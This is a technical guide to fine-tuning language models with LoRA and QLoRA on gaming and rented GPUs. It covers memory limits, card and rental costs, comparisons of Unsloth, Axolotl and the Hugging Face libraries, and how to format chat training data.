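| Card | Largest listed model, QLoRA | Largest listed model, 16-bit LoRA |
|---|---|---|
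| 8 GB | 11B (7.5 GB) | 3B (8 GB) |
| 12 GB | 14B (8.5 GB) | 3B |
| 16 GB | 14B | 3B |
| 24 GB | 27B (22 GB) | 9B (24 GB) |
| 32 GB | 40B (30 GB) | 11B (29 GB) |

A 70B model needs a 48 GB workstation card or larger. Combinations that leave almost no spare memory, such as an 11B model on an 8 GB card, would allow training only on very short texts.

The rows can't all come from the same settings. Between 32B and 70B the table adds 15 GB for 38 billion parameters, but at 4 bits those parameters take up at least 19 GB. Perhaps the 32B figure is generous, since Dettmers and colleagues trained a 33B model on a 24 GB card, with paging. The 8B figure looks too low. NVIDIA lists the longest text that fits when Unsloth trains Llama 3.1 8B with QLoRA at rank 32, beside the limit for a standard Hugging Face setup:

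| Memory | Unsloth | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 2,972 tokens | out of memory |
| 12 GB | 21,848 | 932 |
| 16 GB | 40,724 | 2,551 |
| 24 GB | 78,475 | 5,789 |
| 32 GB | 122,181 | 9,711 |

Comparing the rows shows that each extra token uses about 0.2 MB with Unsloth, which moves some stored results to the computer's main memory, and about 2.4 MB with the Hugging Face setup. Unsloth's limit of 2,972 tokens on an 8 GB card therefore implies that it needs more than 7 GB before processing any text. The higher rank accounts for only half a gigabyte of that. NVIDIA's test card had 32 GB, so the rows for smaller cards are presumably calculations or artificial limits. Even so, 8 GB is a safer minimum than 6 GB for the running example. It is enough only with a trainer that saves memory aggressively, while 12 GB leaves comfortable room.

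All these sizes refer to a model's total parameters, which matters for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion for each token. All the experts must still be in memory, because different tokens may go to different experts and a batch of a few hundred tokens is likely to use nearly all of them. At 4 bits the weights alone take about 11 GB, almost twice as much as in the running example, although each token needs less than half as much arithmetic.

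### When memory runs out

Some remedies cost only time, while others change what the model learns, so the order matters:

1. Reduce the batch size to one. Unsloth describes a batch that is too large as a common cause of the error. The program can add up the gradients from several small batches before each update, so the update still reflects as many conversations. Going from eight conversations at a time to one saves 3.3 GB in the running example.
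2. Turn on gradient checkpointing, if it is off, at some cost in speed.
3. Switch to a trainer that never stores the full output table. Red Hat drops the output term entirely for training methods that use Liger kernels, a set of small GPU programs designed to do this. At 4,000 tokens that would save 2.7 GB.
4. Move part of the model to the computer's ordinary memory, which is called offloading. The input embedding table is the best candidate. It takes up 1.05 GB, but each batch needs only the rows for its own tokens.
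5. Offload some layers too, if the trainer allows it with 4-bit weights. Each layer of the running example is about 112 MB and must travel to the card once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass. Offloading eight layers frees 0.9 GB and adds about 1.8 GB of traffic per batch, which takes less than a tenth of a second over a fast connection. The delay grows with the number of layers and hurts most when batches are small.
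6. Shorten or split the longest texts. The model then can't learn from connections between the parts.
7. Use a smaller model or a larger card.

Lowering the rank, which Red Hat also suggests, saves very little memory in QLoRA. Going from rank 16 to 8 cuts the adapter's memory budget from half a gigabyte to a quarter.

Another option is to train on a temporary, smaller version of the model. In *EMLoC*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) replace each weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones, chosen to preserve the layer's output on a small sample of the training data. They train a LoRA adapter on this smaller model, correct the adapter for the difference between the two models, and attach it to the original. They used this method to fine-tune a 38B model on a 24 GB card without quantization.

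The loss of quality varies widely by task. With an 8B vision-language model reduced to half size for training, EMLoC scored 92.3 on questions about scanned documents, compared with 92.2 for ordinary LoRA on the full model. On another of the seven tests, it scored 48.8, compared with 53.4 for ordinary LoRA, and barely beat a 4B model with ordinary fine-tuning, which scored 48.6. The stand-in also saves memory only during training. A 38B model in 16 bits takes up 76 GB, so running the fine-tuned model on the same 24 GB card would require quantization or offloading.

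### How fast small and large cards train

Avinash (2025), in *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on an RTX 4060, a gaming card with 8 GB. The data came from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Three runs used gradient checkpointing and different combinations of settings:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | AdamW | 8-bit paged AdamW | 8-bit paged AdamW |
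| Examples per batch | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Length limit (tokens) | 512 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Number format | fp16 | fp16 | bfloat16 |
| Tokens per second | 500 | 628 | 360 |
| Peak memory | 6.2 GB | 8.1 GB | 7.9 GB |
| Estimated joules per token | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

Avinash concludes that paged optimizers raise speed by up to 25% and that people with this class of card should avoid bfloat16. The runs can't establish the first claim because Run 2 differs from Run 1 in batch size and length limit as well as optimizer, and processing two examples at once could easily explain a 25% gain by itself. Run 3 differs from Run 2 in both number format and length limit. Its shorter limit shouldn't have slowed it down, so the number format is a more plausible cause, but Avinash ran each configuration only once, and Runs 2 and 3 were both close to the card's memory limit.

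The study's token counts cast doubt on its claim that Run 2 proves the card can train on texts of 2,048 tokens. Runs 2 and 3 each processed exactly 573,206 tokens in a single pass, so raising the limit from 1,024 to 2,048 let in no additional text. The average example was 164 tokens long. Unless the program padded the examples with blank tokens, which would be hard to reconcile with the reported speed, it never processed a long text.

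The energy figures are estimates too, because the card's driver did not report its power draw. Avinash assumed 95 watts and divided by the speed in tokens per second. At the card's limit of 115 watts, the two fp16 runs would have used 0.23 and 0.18 joules per token.

An 8B model needs about five times as much arithmetic per token as this 1.5B model. Scaling the speeds of the two fp16 runs by that factor gives roughly 100 to 125 tokens per second for the running example, if the trainer could fit it into 8 GB.

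AMD measured training speed for Llama 3.1 8B on an MI300X, a data-center card with 192 GB of memory. Unsloth trained on 16,384 tokens every 2.07 seconds, or 7,900 tokens per second, while Hugging Face's library took 2.87 seconds, or 5,700 tokens per second. These runs used 16-bit LoRA and filled every sequence completely, so the speeds are what a well-prepared job can reach.

The RTX 4090, a 24 GB gaming card, lies somewhere in between. Its rated peak for 16-bit matrix arithmetic is about 165 trillion operations per second, compared with about 1,300 trillion for the MI300X. If it reached the same fraction of its peak with Unsloth, it would process about 1,000 tokens per second with 16-bit LoRA. QLoRA would be slower, at 700 to 850 tokens per second if the gap Islam measured applies here. These are rough estimates, since memory speed and software also affect speed.

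### What cards cost in late 2026

Cards for fine-tuning have become much more expensive. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) compares the cheapest available cards in ten countries and finds that prices rose 35% in three months. TechSpot's *The Best GPUs of 2026* (2026) reports that by the end of November, buyers often had to pay two or three times the intended price. TechSpot blames demand from AI companies, rising memory costs and manufacturers' preference for more profitable business hardware.

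PC Gamer's *Graphics card price watch* gives the lowest US prices for new cards, as of early December:

| Card | Memory | Launch price | Lowest price | Per GB of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5050 | 8 GB | $249 | $399 | $50 |
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | $549 | $950 | $79 |
| RX 9060 XT (AMD) | 16 GB | $349 | $710 | $44 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 16 GB | $429 | $780 | $49 |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $999 | $2,120 | $133 |
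| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $1,999 | $6,500 | $203 |

The 16 GB version of the RTX 5060 Ti costs $270 more than the 8 GB version, which sells for $510. For fine-tuning, the extra memory raises the model size limit in Unsloth's table from 11B to 14B and leaves room for much longer texts. PC Gamer considers the 16 GB version a poor deal by comparison, which may be right for games but can mislead someone who wants to train models. The RTX 5070 is faster, but it costs more than the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti and has less memory.

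None of the new cards on the list has 24 GB, so buyers who want that much memory have to look for older models, such as NVIDIA's RTX 3090 and 4090 or AMD's RX 7900 XTX. Used prices are rising as well. TweakTown's *Used graphics card prices rise 5.7% on eBay* (2026) tracked six weeks of sales up to September, during which the price of the RX 7900 XTX rose 27%.

GPUs are cheap to rent, but prices change quickly. In early September, GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* listed the RTX 3090 from 4 cents an hour, the RTX 4090 from 6 cents and the RTX 5090 from 14 cents. Those were the lowest offers anywhere, including spot rentals, which the provider can interrupt. In one week of November, overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, which collects prices from the rental services RunPod and Vast.ai, recorded a 90% rise in the cheapest listing for NVIDIA's L40, to 51 cents an hour, and a 71% fall in the cheapest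 for the A10, to 24 cents.

An ordinary listed price is a better basis for planning. *RTX PRO 4500 or a GeForce RTX 5090* (Mills, 2026) gives a price of 92 cents an hour from the rental company Massed Compute for an RTX PRO 4500, a workstation card with the same 32 GB as the RTX 5090. For the price of a new RTX 5090, a customer could rent the RTX PRO 4500 for about 7,000 hours, or more than nine months without a break. The $780 price of an RTX 5060 Ti would cover about 850 hours. Someone who fine-tunes a model a few times a month therefore has little financial reason to buy a card, unless they also want it for running models or playing games.

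Google's Colab and Kaggle have for years offered free, time-limited notebook sessions on older cards such as the 16 GB T4, which Unsloth supports. AMD gives members of its developer program free credits for MI300X notebooks.

### The bill for the running example

The cost of a run is the number of tokens divided by the tokens processed per hour, times the hourly price. On the MI300X, at the speed AMD measured with Unsloth, the running example would take 3,000,000 tokens / 7,900 tokens per second = 380 seconds, or just over six minutes. At GPUTable's September price of $1.11 an hour, the run would cost 12 cents. On December 3, the *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index* listed the MI300X on RunPod at 50 cents an hour, which would reduce the cost to 5 cents.

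The other rows below are based on the estimates above. The electricity cost assumes a price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and an RTX 4090 drawing its full 450 watts. It doesn't include the power used by the rest of the computer.

| Card | Training time | Energy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned RTX 4060 | 7 to 8 hours | 0.6 to 0.8 kWh | 13 to 16 cents |
| Owned RTX 4090 | 60 to 70 minutes | about 0.5 kWh | about 10 cents |
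| RTX 4090, rented at 6 cents an hour | 60 to 70 minutes | included | 6 to 7 cents |
| MI300X, rented at $0.50 to $1.11 an hour | 6 minutes | included | 5 to 12 cents |

Some rentals in the table cost less than the electricity for an owned card, but the table counts only training time. The customer also pays while the machine downloads the model, installs software and tests the result. Two hours at Mills's price of 92 cents an hour would cost $1.84, and a failed first attempt might double that. Preparing the data will usually cost far more than the rental, at least if working time is counted.

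A managed service runs the hardware for the customer. Tinker, from Thinking Machines, trains LoRA adapters on the company's own machines, while the customer supplies the data and controls the training steps from an ordinary computer. Such services usually charge by the token, and the running example would be billed for three million training tokens. At less than about 60 cents per million, it would cost less than two hours on the Massed Compute card.

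The larger advantage of a hosted service is access to models too large for any gaming card's memory. But the data leaves the customer's premises, and the provider can shut the service down, as OpenAI is doing with its own.

### AMD cards, Macs and 128 GB desktops

Most fine-tuning software appeared first on NVIDIA cards, but the gap between NVIDIA and AMD has narrowed. In July 2026 AMD announced full Unsloth support for its Radeon RX 7000 and 9000 series on Windows and Linux, including 4-bit training. The older RX 6000 series has limited support, and only on Linux. Full support makes the 16 GB RX 9060 XT, the cheapest card per gigabyte in PC Gamer's list, a realistic choice for the running example. AMD still recommends Linux for the broadest support, and training on several of its cards at once doesn't work on Windows.

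In Apple's computers, the main processor and the graphics processor share one pool of memory, so a Mac with 32 GB or more can hold models too large for most gaming cards. Unsloth's requirements page lists training on Apple chips as still to come, but Apple's open-source library, MLX, can already train LoRA adapters on quantized models.

Small desktop machines with 128 GB of shared memory use the same principle. NVIDIA's DGX Spark uses the GB10 chip, and AMD's Ryzen AI Max chips go into similar computers. overfeed.news puts the GB10's usable memory at 119 GB and its typical rent at 37 cents an hour, compared with about $1.40 for a 96 GB RTX PRO 6000. By Unsloth's minimums, 119 GB is enough for QLoRA on a 90B model or 16-bit LoRA on a 40B model. Full fine-tuning of the running example without a master copy needs 96 GB, so it would also fit, with some room for text. Training on these machines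 is slow because their memory is several times slower than an RTX 4090's, and a 90B model needs about eleven times as much arithmetic per token as an 8B one.

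## Choosing a trainer: Unsloth, Axolotl and the libraries beneath them

Unsloth and Axolotl rely on the same underlying libraries, and with the same data and settings they should produce nearly the same adapter. They differ in speed, memory use and how the user configures the training run.

### One training step, library by library

PyTorch is at the bottom of the stack. It does the matrix arithmetic on the graphics card and can compute gradients automatically. bitsandbytes, started by *QLoRA*'s lead author, Tim Dettmers, stores the weights in 4 bits. Three more libraries come from Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts most open-weight models. Transformers contains the code for each model's layers, PEFT adds the adapter, and TRL runs the training loop.

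Before training starts, Transformers reads the model from disk, bitsandbytes quantizes it, and PEFT attaches an adapter to each chosen matrix. One step then goes like this:

1. TRL puts the next few conversations, already converted to tokens, into a batch.
2. Transformers runs the forward pass, layer by layer.
3. At each weight matrix, bitsandbytes expands the 4-bit codes to 16-bit numbers, PyTorch multiplies, and PEFT's code adds the adapter's output.
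4. TRL's trainer gets the loss by comparing the model's output with the tokens that really came next.
5. PyTorch, which has recorded every operation of the forward pass, works back through that record to compute the gradients.
6. The optimizer updates the adapter. Many people use the AdamW from bitsandbytes, which keeps its running averages in 8 bits. In the running example they take 84 MB instead of 336 MB.

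A trainer can replace some of these parts and keep the others. Hugging Face's *Unsloth Integration* gives a script of about forty lines in which Unsloth loads the model and attaches the adapter, and TRL's ordinary trainer runs the training. Axolotl also builds on the Hugging Face libraries, but the user never has to call them.

Obozov, Griot and colleagues (2026) argue in *torchtune* that the stack pulls in too many other packages and scatters decisions about the model, the adapter and the training loop over several libraries, which makes small changes hard. They are presenting a competing library from Meta, which uses PyTorch without Transformers, but a shared stack does spread faults as well as features. In 2024, an error in how it accumulated gradients affected many tools at once.

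### How Unsloth saves time and memory

Unsloth mostly rewrites steps 2 to 5 without changing what they calculate. Han (2023), in *Introducing Unsloth*, starts with the gradients, which he derived by hand instead of leaving them to PyTorch. The order of multiplication matters a great deal here. For a batch of tokens, the gradient for the adapter matrix A is, apart from a constant, a product of three matrices:

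BᵀȲXᵀ

X holds the layer's inputs and Ȳ the gradients of its outputs, with one column per token. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and one 500-token conversation in the running example, calculating (BᵀȲ)Xᵀ takes 66 million multiply-adds. Calculating Bᵀ(ȲXᵀ) gives the same answer but takes 8.7 billion, because ȲXᵀ is the full gradient for W, which LoRA is supposed to avoid computing.

Correct bracketing of the matrix products can't explain much of Unsloth's lead over PEFT, although Han calls it critical. PEFT computes the forward pass as B(Ax), so PyTorch's automatic gradients already multiply in the order that takes less computation. Deriving the gradients by hand has other benefits, such as letting the program overwrite values it no longer needs.

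A larger saving probably comes from fusing operations. A kernel, a program that runs on the GPU, reads its inputs from VRAM, calculates, and writes the result back. *Chronicals* (Nair, 2026) gives two reasons why many small kernels waste time. Starting a kernel takes 5 to 10 microseconds, however little it does. NVIDIA's A100 can also do 156 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to move one byte. Simple steps such as computing the loss do only about one operation per byte, so the chip is mostly idle while data moves.

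Unsloth combines several operations in one kernel, written in OpenAI's Triton language. In the feed-forward step, for example, the model applies an activation function to the gate matrix's output and multiplies the result by the up matrix's output. With two kernels, the program reads the gate values, writes the activated values, reads them back, reads the up values and writes the product. A fused kernel doesn't write and reread the activated values, so it makes three passes through memory instead of five.

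The loss is where fusion saves the most memory. For one position in the text, with a score z for every token in the vocabulary and c as the correct token, it is:

L = −z(c) + log Σ exp(z)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, but the program can compute a few thousand scores at a time, add their exponentials to a running total and discard them. Nair's example is a batch of 8 texts of 1,024 tokens with a vocabulary of 151,936. The full table of scores would take up 4.97 GB, and the chunked version needs 135 MB. The backward pass can work in chunks too, since the gradient for each score is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one.

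Anyone can get this part without Unsloth. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), adding Liger kernels to a Hugging Face script takes one line, raises speed by 20% and cuts memory use by up to 60%. But the benefit depends heavily on the data. When Obozov and colleagues turned on their own chunked loss for full fine-tuning, peak memory fell only from 8.60 to 8.41 GB for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and rose slightly for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They were training on Alpaca, whose examples are so short that the table of scores was probably never large.

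Unsloth can also reduce the VRAM used by gradient checkpointing by keeping the stored layer inputs in the computer's main memory until the backward pass needs them. In the running example, this frees about 1 GB at 4,000 tokens.

### From "30x faster" to 25%

In Unsloth's launch post of December 2023, Han promised that a paid version called Max would train 30 times faster, cutting a run on Alpaca from 85 hours to 3. He said the free version would be twice as fast and use half the memory.

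The post's timings show how much the baseline contributed to the large speedups. On one T4 card, training on the SlimOrca dataset took 391 hours with Hugging Face's code and 51 hours with Unsloth Max, a factor of 7.6. On two T4s, Hugging Face's code took 1,301 hours and Unsloth took 54, so Unsloth gained nothing from the extra card. The speedup rose to 24 because the baseline became more than three times slower, which suggests a badly configured two-card run more than a fast trainer. The two-card result isn't relevant to someone with one card.

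By 2026 the claims had become smaller and easier to check. Unsloth (2026) describes three changes made with NVIDIA in May, which together are supposed to make training about 25% faster:

| Change | What it avoids | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Caching information about packed texts | Rebuilding it in every layer | 14.3% per batch (Qwen3-14B, QLoRA) |
| Two buffers for checkpoints | Waiting for each layer's input to arrive from main memory | 8.4% at 8B, 6.7% at 14B, 4.6% at 32B |
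| Sorting tokens by expert once | Searching the batch again for each expert | 10% to 15% (gpt-oss) |

Packing means joining several short conversations into one long sequence instead of filling the gaps with blank tokens. The model needs a mask to stop tokens in one conversation from drawing on another. The mask is the same for every layer, but Unsloth had been rebuilding it for each one, which took 13.7 milliseconds per layer in a test with 2,048 tokens. For a model with 16 layers, building it once should save 15 × 13.7, or about 206 milliseconds per step, and the measured saving on Llama-3.2-1B was 199 milliseconds.

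With a second buffer, the card can copy one layer's input from main memory while it computes on another's, rather than alternating between copying and computing. The second buffer uses 0.37 GB of VRAM for an 8B model. Unsloth measured the speedup on NVIDIA's B200, a data-center chip. A gaming card does the arithmetic much more slowly, so copying is likely to be a smaller part of each step, and overlapping it with computation would save proportionally less time.

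The 25% figure seems to come from multiplying the two gains, since 1.143 × 1.084 is 1.24. But the gains came from different models, and the routing change helps only mixture-of-experts models. A reasonable guess for the running example is a 10% to 20% gain from the May update, provided the job uses packing.

### Inkling 2 Mini on a 24 GB card

In November 2026 Unsloth added support for Inkling 2 Mini, a mixture-of-experts model from Thinking Machines with 26.4 billion parameters. Unsloth's *Fine-tuning Inkling 2 Mini Guide* compares QLoRA training in Unsloth with the standard stack of Transformers, PEFT and TRL. Both used rank 16 and four texts per update, one at a time:

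| Card | Text length | Unsloth | Standard stack | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 80 GB | 2,048 tokens | 9.09 s, 29.4 GiB | 16.49 s, 58.3 GiB | 1.81 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 1,024 tokens | 2.94 s, 25.7 GiB | 9.09 s, 55.4 GiB | 3.10 |

Each time is the median for one update, measured over steps 6 to 25 of two or three runs. Neither run in the table would fit on a 24 GB card. Unsloth reports a peak of 21.1 GB on a card that size, but for a run tuned to it.

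Most of the memory gap comes from how the model stores its weights. When Transformers loads a model in 4 bits with bitsandbytes, it quantizes the weights stored in PyTorch's standard object for a single weight matrix. Inkling has 128 experts per layer and stores their matrices together in three-dimensional blocks. Transformers skips these blocks, so the experts stay in 16 bits. The loaded model took 47.8 GiB, almost as much as the 49.2 GiB that all 26.4 billion parameters would take in 16 bits. Unsloth quantizes the experts while loading and needs 14.5 GiB.

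So the memory comparison is between a 4-bit model and a mostly 16-bit one, even though both runs were nominally QLoRA. If anything, the baseline's 16-bit experts should have made it faster, because the program didn't have to expand them at every step, so they don't explain why it was slower. Axolotl could already quantize experts in March, so the standard stack was not the only alternative.

The opposite mistake, quantizing something that should have stayed in 16 bits, is harder to notice. Inkling runs 12 of its 24 layers three times for each token, and small matrices called message gates control what passes from one round to the next. The standard stack quantized these gates along with everything else. The first training losses were 3.4 to 3.9, compared with 0.4 to 1.2 when the gates stayed in 16 bits. This means the model typically gave the right token a 2% or 3% chance instead of 30% to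 67%. Repeating the layers may have compounded the rounding error.

Nothing crashed, so training would have gone ahead, and the adapter would have used much of its capacity to repair the damage. A finished chat model usually starts at a loss of around 1 on ordinary conversations, and someone who knows this would catch the problem at the first step.

Unsloth also reports smaller memory savings of 2.29 GB from computing the loss in chunks and a further 1.1 GB per card from limiting the space for temporarily expanded experts. The model also trains on Kaggle's free pair of T4 cards, at about 27 seconds per update. At four conversations per update, the running example's data would take roughly 11 hours. The measurements are all Unsloth's own, and they cover speed and memory over a few dozen steps, not the quality of a finished model.

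### What other people measured

Independent tests mostly confirm that Unsloth is faster than an ordinary Hugging Face setup, but by less than its headlines suggest. In preliminary tests, *StatLLaMA* (2026) found it 1.5 to 2 times as fast as Hugging Face's trainer, with 20% to 30% less memory use. AMD's timings for Llama 3.1 8B imply that Unsloth is 1.39 times as fast. In *LoRAFusion* (2025), a different set of fused LoRA kernels made training the same model 1.26 times as fast on average, so gains of this size are plausible from kernels alone.

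Unsloth's speed lead shrinks against a better baseline. Weights & Biases' *Trainer performance comparison* (2024) compared trainers on a 16-bit LoRA job, using Llama 3 8B and an RTX 4090. Turning on PyTorch's compiler, which fuses operations automatically, made torchtune 15% faster. Unsloth was still 23% faster than the compiled version, but its lead over the uncompiled one would have been about 42%. Axolotl was 3% slower than torchtune in a single run.

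Two years later, Obozov and colleagues ran 16-bit LoRA on Qwen3-8B with all three trainers, on a data-center H100. Torchtune processed 2,745 tokens per second, Unsloth 1,836 and Axolotl 1,609. Unsloth used the least memory at 16.8 GB, just below torchtune's 17.2 GB, while Axolotl used 27.9 GB. Torchtune's developers ran the test with every torchtune optimization on, and a fully tuned Axolotl might have done better. Torchtune's speed advantage also has little practical value now, because Meta wound down its development in 2025.

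| Measured by | Model and card | Compared with | Unsloth's relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Llama 3.1 8B, MI300X | Hugging Face | 1.39 |
| *StatLLaMA* | small and medium GPU setups | Hugging Face | 1.5 to 2 |
| Weights & Biases | Llama 3 8B, RTX 4090 | compiled torchtune | 1.23 |
| Obozov and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, H100 | Axolotl | 1.14 |
| Obozov and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, H100 | torchtune | 0.67 |
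| Unsloth | Inkling 2 Mini, A100 | Hugging Face | 1.81 |

Nair, who was testing the rival framework Chronicals, reports that Unsloth reached 46,000 tokens per second on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, but with gradients of exactly zero, so the model wasn't learning. With working gradients, the speed was 11,736 tokens per second. Nair blames a fast mode that switches off gradients for some layers.

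The warning is useful whatever caused the fault, but Nair's claim that Chronicals is 3.5 times as fast as Unsloth calls for caution. In these benchmarks, both frameworks ran LoRA at about a quarter to a third of the speed of full fine-tuning. LoRA should need less arithmetic per token, so the LoRA and full fine-tuning runs probably differed in more than the training method.

Settings can matter more than the choice of trainer. When Obozov and colleagues tested full fine-tuning on Qwen3-8B, packing Alpaca's short examples into sequences of 2,048 tokens raised the speed from 3,037 to 8,094 tokens per second. In their LoRA runs on the same model, the fastest trainer was only 1.7 times as fast as the slowest. For the running example on one card, Unsloth will probably be 1.2 to 2 times as fast as a reasonable Hugging Face setup. Its lower memory use may be the better reason to choose it, since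 that can determine whether a job fits on the card.

### Axolotl's configuration file

Wing Lian started Axolotl as a side project after the release of Meta's first LLaMA model. He came from back-end engineering, and in Cerebral Valley's *Axolotl is Flying the Flag for Open-Source AI* he describes the intended user as someone like himself, an application developer who has to add AI to a product and knows the data better than the machine learning. Such a user writes no training code. A text file in the YAML format, which consists of names and values, describes the whole job. For the running example it could look like this:

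```yaml
base_model: meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct
load_in_4bit: true          # store the base weights in 4 bits
adapter: qlora
lora_r: 16                  # rank
lora_alpha: 16              # strength of the correction
lora_target_linear: true    # all seven matrices in each layer

datasets:
  - path: conversations.jsonl
    ds_type: json
    type: chat_template     # use the model's own chat format

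sequence_len: 2048          # longest sequence, in tokens
sample_packing: true        # join short conversations
flash_attention: true       # keeps packed conversations apart
micro_batch_size: 1         # sequences on the card at once
gradient_accumulation_steps: 4
gradient_checkpointing: true

num_epochs: 2               # passes through the data
optimizer: paged_adamw_8bit
learning_rate: 0.0002
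bf16: true
output_dir: ./adapter
```

Running `axolotl train` followed by the file's name starts the run. With conversations of about 500 tokens, packing fits about four into each sequence. Each update covers four sequences, or up to 8,192 tokens, so the example's 3 million tokens take about 370 updates. Lian says packing alone often makes training 50% to 100% faster.

The file also records the run's settings. Anyone with the same file, data and software versions can repeat the job, and comparing two files shows which settings changed between experiments. A Python script can in principle do the same, but people tend to edit scripts and notebooks as they go.

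Axolotl has added features quickly in 2026. Since March, it has been able to store a mixture-of-experts model's experts in 4 bits with the setting `quantize_moe_experts: true`, which avoids the memory problem that the standard stack had with Inkling. In September it gained a command that exports the fine-tuned model to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. It also added training on NVFP4 weights and the ability to send jobs to remote services that work like Thinking Machines' Tinker.

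### Training without code

Axolotl now comes with documentation for coding agents, such as Claude Code and Cursor. The command `axolotl agent-docs` prints instructions for each type of training, and `axolotl config-schema` lists every field the configuration file accepts. Both come with the installed package, which should help an agent that remembers field names from an older version. Unsloth offers its documentation through an MCP server, a standard way for AI programs to look things up.

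A user can describe a job in plain English and let an agent write the configuration, start the run, read the error message and try again. YAML suits this well because the agent can check the file against the list of fields before renting hardware. But an agent that treats a finished run as a success could miss zero gradients or a badly quantized layer. Asking it to report the first loss and the size of the gradients can help catch these problems.

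Unsloth also has a graphical interface, Unsloth Studio, which is still in beta. It runs on the user's own machine, either in a browser or as a desktop app. The user can upload data or have Studio generate a dataset from PDF, Word or text files, then train a chosen model, chat with it and export it. Training on Macs is listed as working in Studio, but Unsloth's requirements page still describes it as coming. Studio can also run code, so it is sensible that anyone who opens it to other computers must first set an administrator password.

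LLaMA-Factory, which began in China, had a browser interface earlier. EVAL's *Fine-Tuning in 2026* (2026), a newsletter comparison, praises its wide choice of models and recommends it for a first attempt. It lists as drawbacks uneven documentation, too many settings with too little guidance, and errors that are harder to trace through a graphical interface. These are one commentator's impressions, and not all the details are accurate. The newsletter gives Axolotl's February version as 0.29.0, but the October 27 release was 0.21.1.

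Red Hat's Training Hub is somewhere between a script and a graphical interface. The user calls one Python function with a model, a data file and a few settings. Since version 0.4.0, Training Hub has used Unsloth for LoRA and QLoRA training. Red Hat sells support for Training Hub to companies.

### Who runs and pays for the tools

The brothers Daniel and Michael Han founded Unsloth in 2023 without outside money and asked for partners in their launch post. Y Combinator's *Unsloth AI* lists the company in the startup program's summer 2024 group, with a team of eight. Lightspeed's *Unsloth* lists it among the venture capital firm's investments but gives no amount. The core software is free under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, according to Han and Han's *Unsloth* (2023). Studio's interface has a stricter license, AGPL-3.0, which requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network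 to share its source code.

Lian is chief executive of the company that now develops Axolotl, which is also free under Apache 2.0. In December 2023 the project received a grant from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm's *Announcing our latest open source AI grants* stresses that the program gives grants and does not invest. Axolotl still asks for sponsors. By default it collects data on the user's system, model types and errors, but not personal data or file paths. Setting `AXOLOTL_DO_NOT_TRACK=1` turns this off.

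PEFT and TRL are more likely to stay maintained than a tool from a small startup because Hugging Face, which maintains them, is a much larger business, although torchtune is an example of how a large company's backing doesn't guarantee this. Switching is fairly easy in any case. Unsloth's saved models work with Transformers, so a finished adapter would still be usable if Unsloth shut down.

### Which tool for whom, and what goes wrong

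Unsloth is the best starting point for the running example on a single gaming card. It needs the least memory of the usual choices, and its ready-made notebooks need few changes. Studio is easier to start with for people who don't program.

Axolotl suits people who will repeat the job many times, share it with colleagues or later move to several GPUs. Plain TRL is better for people who want to change the training method or need a model that Unsloth doesn't support yet. According to EVAL, Unsloth's hand-written kernels can lag behind new models by days or weeks. TRL users can also add Unsloth later by changing how the script loads the model.

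Installation causes more trouble than any of these differences. The Weights & Biases comparison called updating Axolotl "a bit of a crapshoot" in 2024, and Lian himself says that changes in the libraries underneath can break it. These are the failures to expect:

- **Conflicting packages.** Each trainer wants particular versions of the shared libraries, and Axolotl needs at least Python 3.12 and PyTorch 2.13. Installing a second trainer beside the first can break both, so each should have its own virtual environment, a separate folder of Python packages.
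- **The wrong PyTorch build.** PyTorch comes in different builds for different versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software. With the wrong one, PyTorch may not find the card at all. Unsloth's install command picks a build automatically, while Axolotl's instructions tell the user to set it.
- **An older card.** On NVIDIA hardware, Axolotl needs the Ampere generation (the RTX 30 series) or newer for bfloat16 and its fast attention code. The free T4 cards are older. Unsloth switches to another 16-bit format on them.
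- **An outdated script.** TRL's settings change between versions. Many older tutorials pass it a text limit called `max_seq_length`, which is now `max_length`.

Lian recommends Docker, which runs a complete, tested set of software in a container, and says a rented machine can be ready in two or three minutes. Docker doesn't help with a script written for another version, so it is worth saving the list of installed packages with each configuration file. After any update, a 20-step trial on the longest conversations will show whether the job still fits in memory, the first loss is normal and the gradients are above zero.

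## Preparing the training examples

Before training, each conversation has to become a single sequence of tokens, with marks that show who is speaking and where each message stops. Suppose a lamp shop wants a model to answer its customers. As raw text, one exchange from its email archive might read:

> Can I return a lamp after 40 days? No, returns close after 30 days, but we can repair it.

Nothing here separates the customer's words from the shop's. According to Unsloth's *Datasets Guide*, raw text suits continued pretraining, in which a model learns to continue documents. To teach it to answer, the shop needs a structured record:

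```json
{"prompt": "Can I return a lamp after 40 days?",
 "completion": "No, returns close after 30 days, but we can repair it."}
```

For longer conversations, the record is a list of messages, each with its content and a role, such as user, assistant or system. (A system message gives standing instructions.) The trainer then applies the model's chat template, a short script that comes with the model and turns the record into one sequence. In the format that Meta's *Llama 3.1* page describes, the pieces come in this order:

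| Piece | Purpose | Counts toward the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Start-of-text marker | Opens the whole sequence | No |
| Header with the word "user" between two header markers | Shows who speaks next | No |
| The question about the lamp | | No |
| End-of-turn marker | Closes the question | No |
| Header with the word "assistant" | Shows where the answer begins | No |
| The answer | | Yes |
| End-of-turn marker | Closes the answer | Yes |

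Each marker is a single token in the vocabulary. The model learned their meanings during the developer's post-training. In the Axolotl file for the running example, the line `type: chat_template` enables this conversion.

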